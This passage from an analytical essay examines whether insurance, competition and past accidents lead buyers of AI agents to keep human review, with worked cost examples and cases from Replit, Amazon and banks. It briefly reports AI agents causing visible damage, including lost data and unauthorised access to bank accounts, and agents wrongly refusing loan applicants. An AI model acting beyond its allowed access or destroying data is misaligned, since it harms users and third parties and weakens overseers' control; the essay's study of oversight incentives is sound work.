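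Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Many of those who lost their jobs were managers, so the total doesn't show how many senior engineers were left to review code. But cutting experienced staff while agents produce more work leaves less time for each review.

### How insurance changes the buyer's losses

Insurers can give buyers a reason to prevent accidents before one happens. A buyer with full insurance loses little when its agent makes a mistake, so it has less reason to pay for review. It has more reason if its insurer stops covering AI. Insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from standard liability policies since January 2026, according to the American Banker article on model risk.

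Suppose each action by a lender's AI agent has a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 million claim, and human reviewers catch half of the errors. If the lender pays the first $100,000 of a claim and its insurer pays the rest, reviewing an action saves the lender $5 on average. If the policy excludes claims caused by AI, the same review saves $50. A lender whose reviews cost $20 each would therefore pay for them only if its insurance excluded those claims.

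An insurer could also offer cover on condition that a person approves large transfers or that an outside firm audits the agent every year. If the insurer asks only whether a person approves each transfer, someone who approves them without checking would meet the condition. An insurer that pays for missed errors has a reason to ask for more, such as the results of a test with planted errors.

Pressure from insurers would apply only to harm that leads to a claim, so it would do little for loan applicants whom an agent wrongly refuses. The fact that insurers may exclude AI from coverage also doesn't show how many do, or whether their customers now review their agents' work more in response. An uninsured buyer might instead use its agents less, or accept the risk.

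### Why caution after an accident may fade

An accident makes a buyer think errors are more likely or more expensive than it had assumed. That belief can reasonably weaken with time. Suppose a lender's agent gets one of its first 1,000 transfers wrong. If a review costs $5 and catches half the errors, it pays to review transfers above $10,000. If the next 9,000 transfers all go well, the observed error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and it pays to review only transfers above $100,000. A lender that relaxes for this reason is learning from evidence, as the optimists expect.

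People may also relax their oversight much sooner than the evidence justifies. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggested that a single correct result might be enough. Accidents that happen to other people may have little effect, since developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were no more careful about approvals than those who didn't.

A faster rival can take customers every day, so competition will probably weaken a company's response to an accident unless the company turns that response into a lasting limit on what the agent can do.

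The evidence on competition is stronger in one respect, because it covers millions of inspections and loan applications. It is fairly good evidence that competition loosens checks when customers benefit from leniency and other people bear the harm, or when the losses come years later. But each extra competitor had a modest effect, and applying findings about garages and mortgage lenders to AI agents is an inference.

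The evidence that accidents lead to tighter control is about AI agents themselves, but it covers very few cases. Replit and Amazon both responded within weeks to visible damage that threatened their own business, as did the banks that shut out customers' agents after reports of unauthorised access. The small rise in the share of companies that told KPMG they ban some autonomous decisions might reflect similar experiences or chance. None of this shows that buyers kept people more closely involved for long.

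Reported accidents are also a biased sample. Lemkin described his in public, and thousands of shoppers noticed Amazon's. A company that quietly restores its data has no reason to tell anyone, whether or not it tightens control afterwards. If an agent wrongly refuses loans, there may be no event for a newspaper to report. Most known cases are therefore ones where the optimists expect a strong response. These cases can't show how buyers respond when the harm is slow, is hard to see or falls on someone else.
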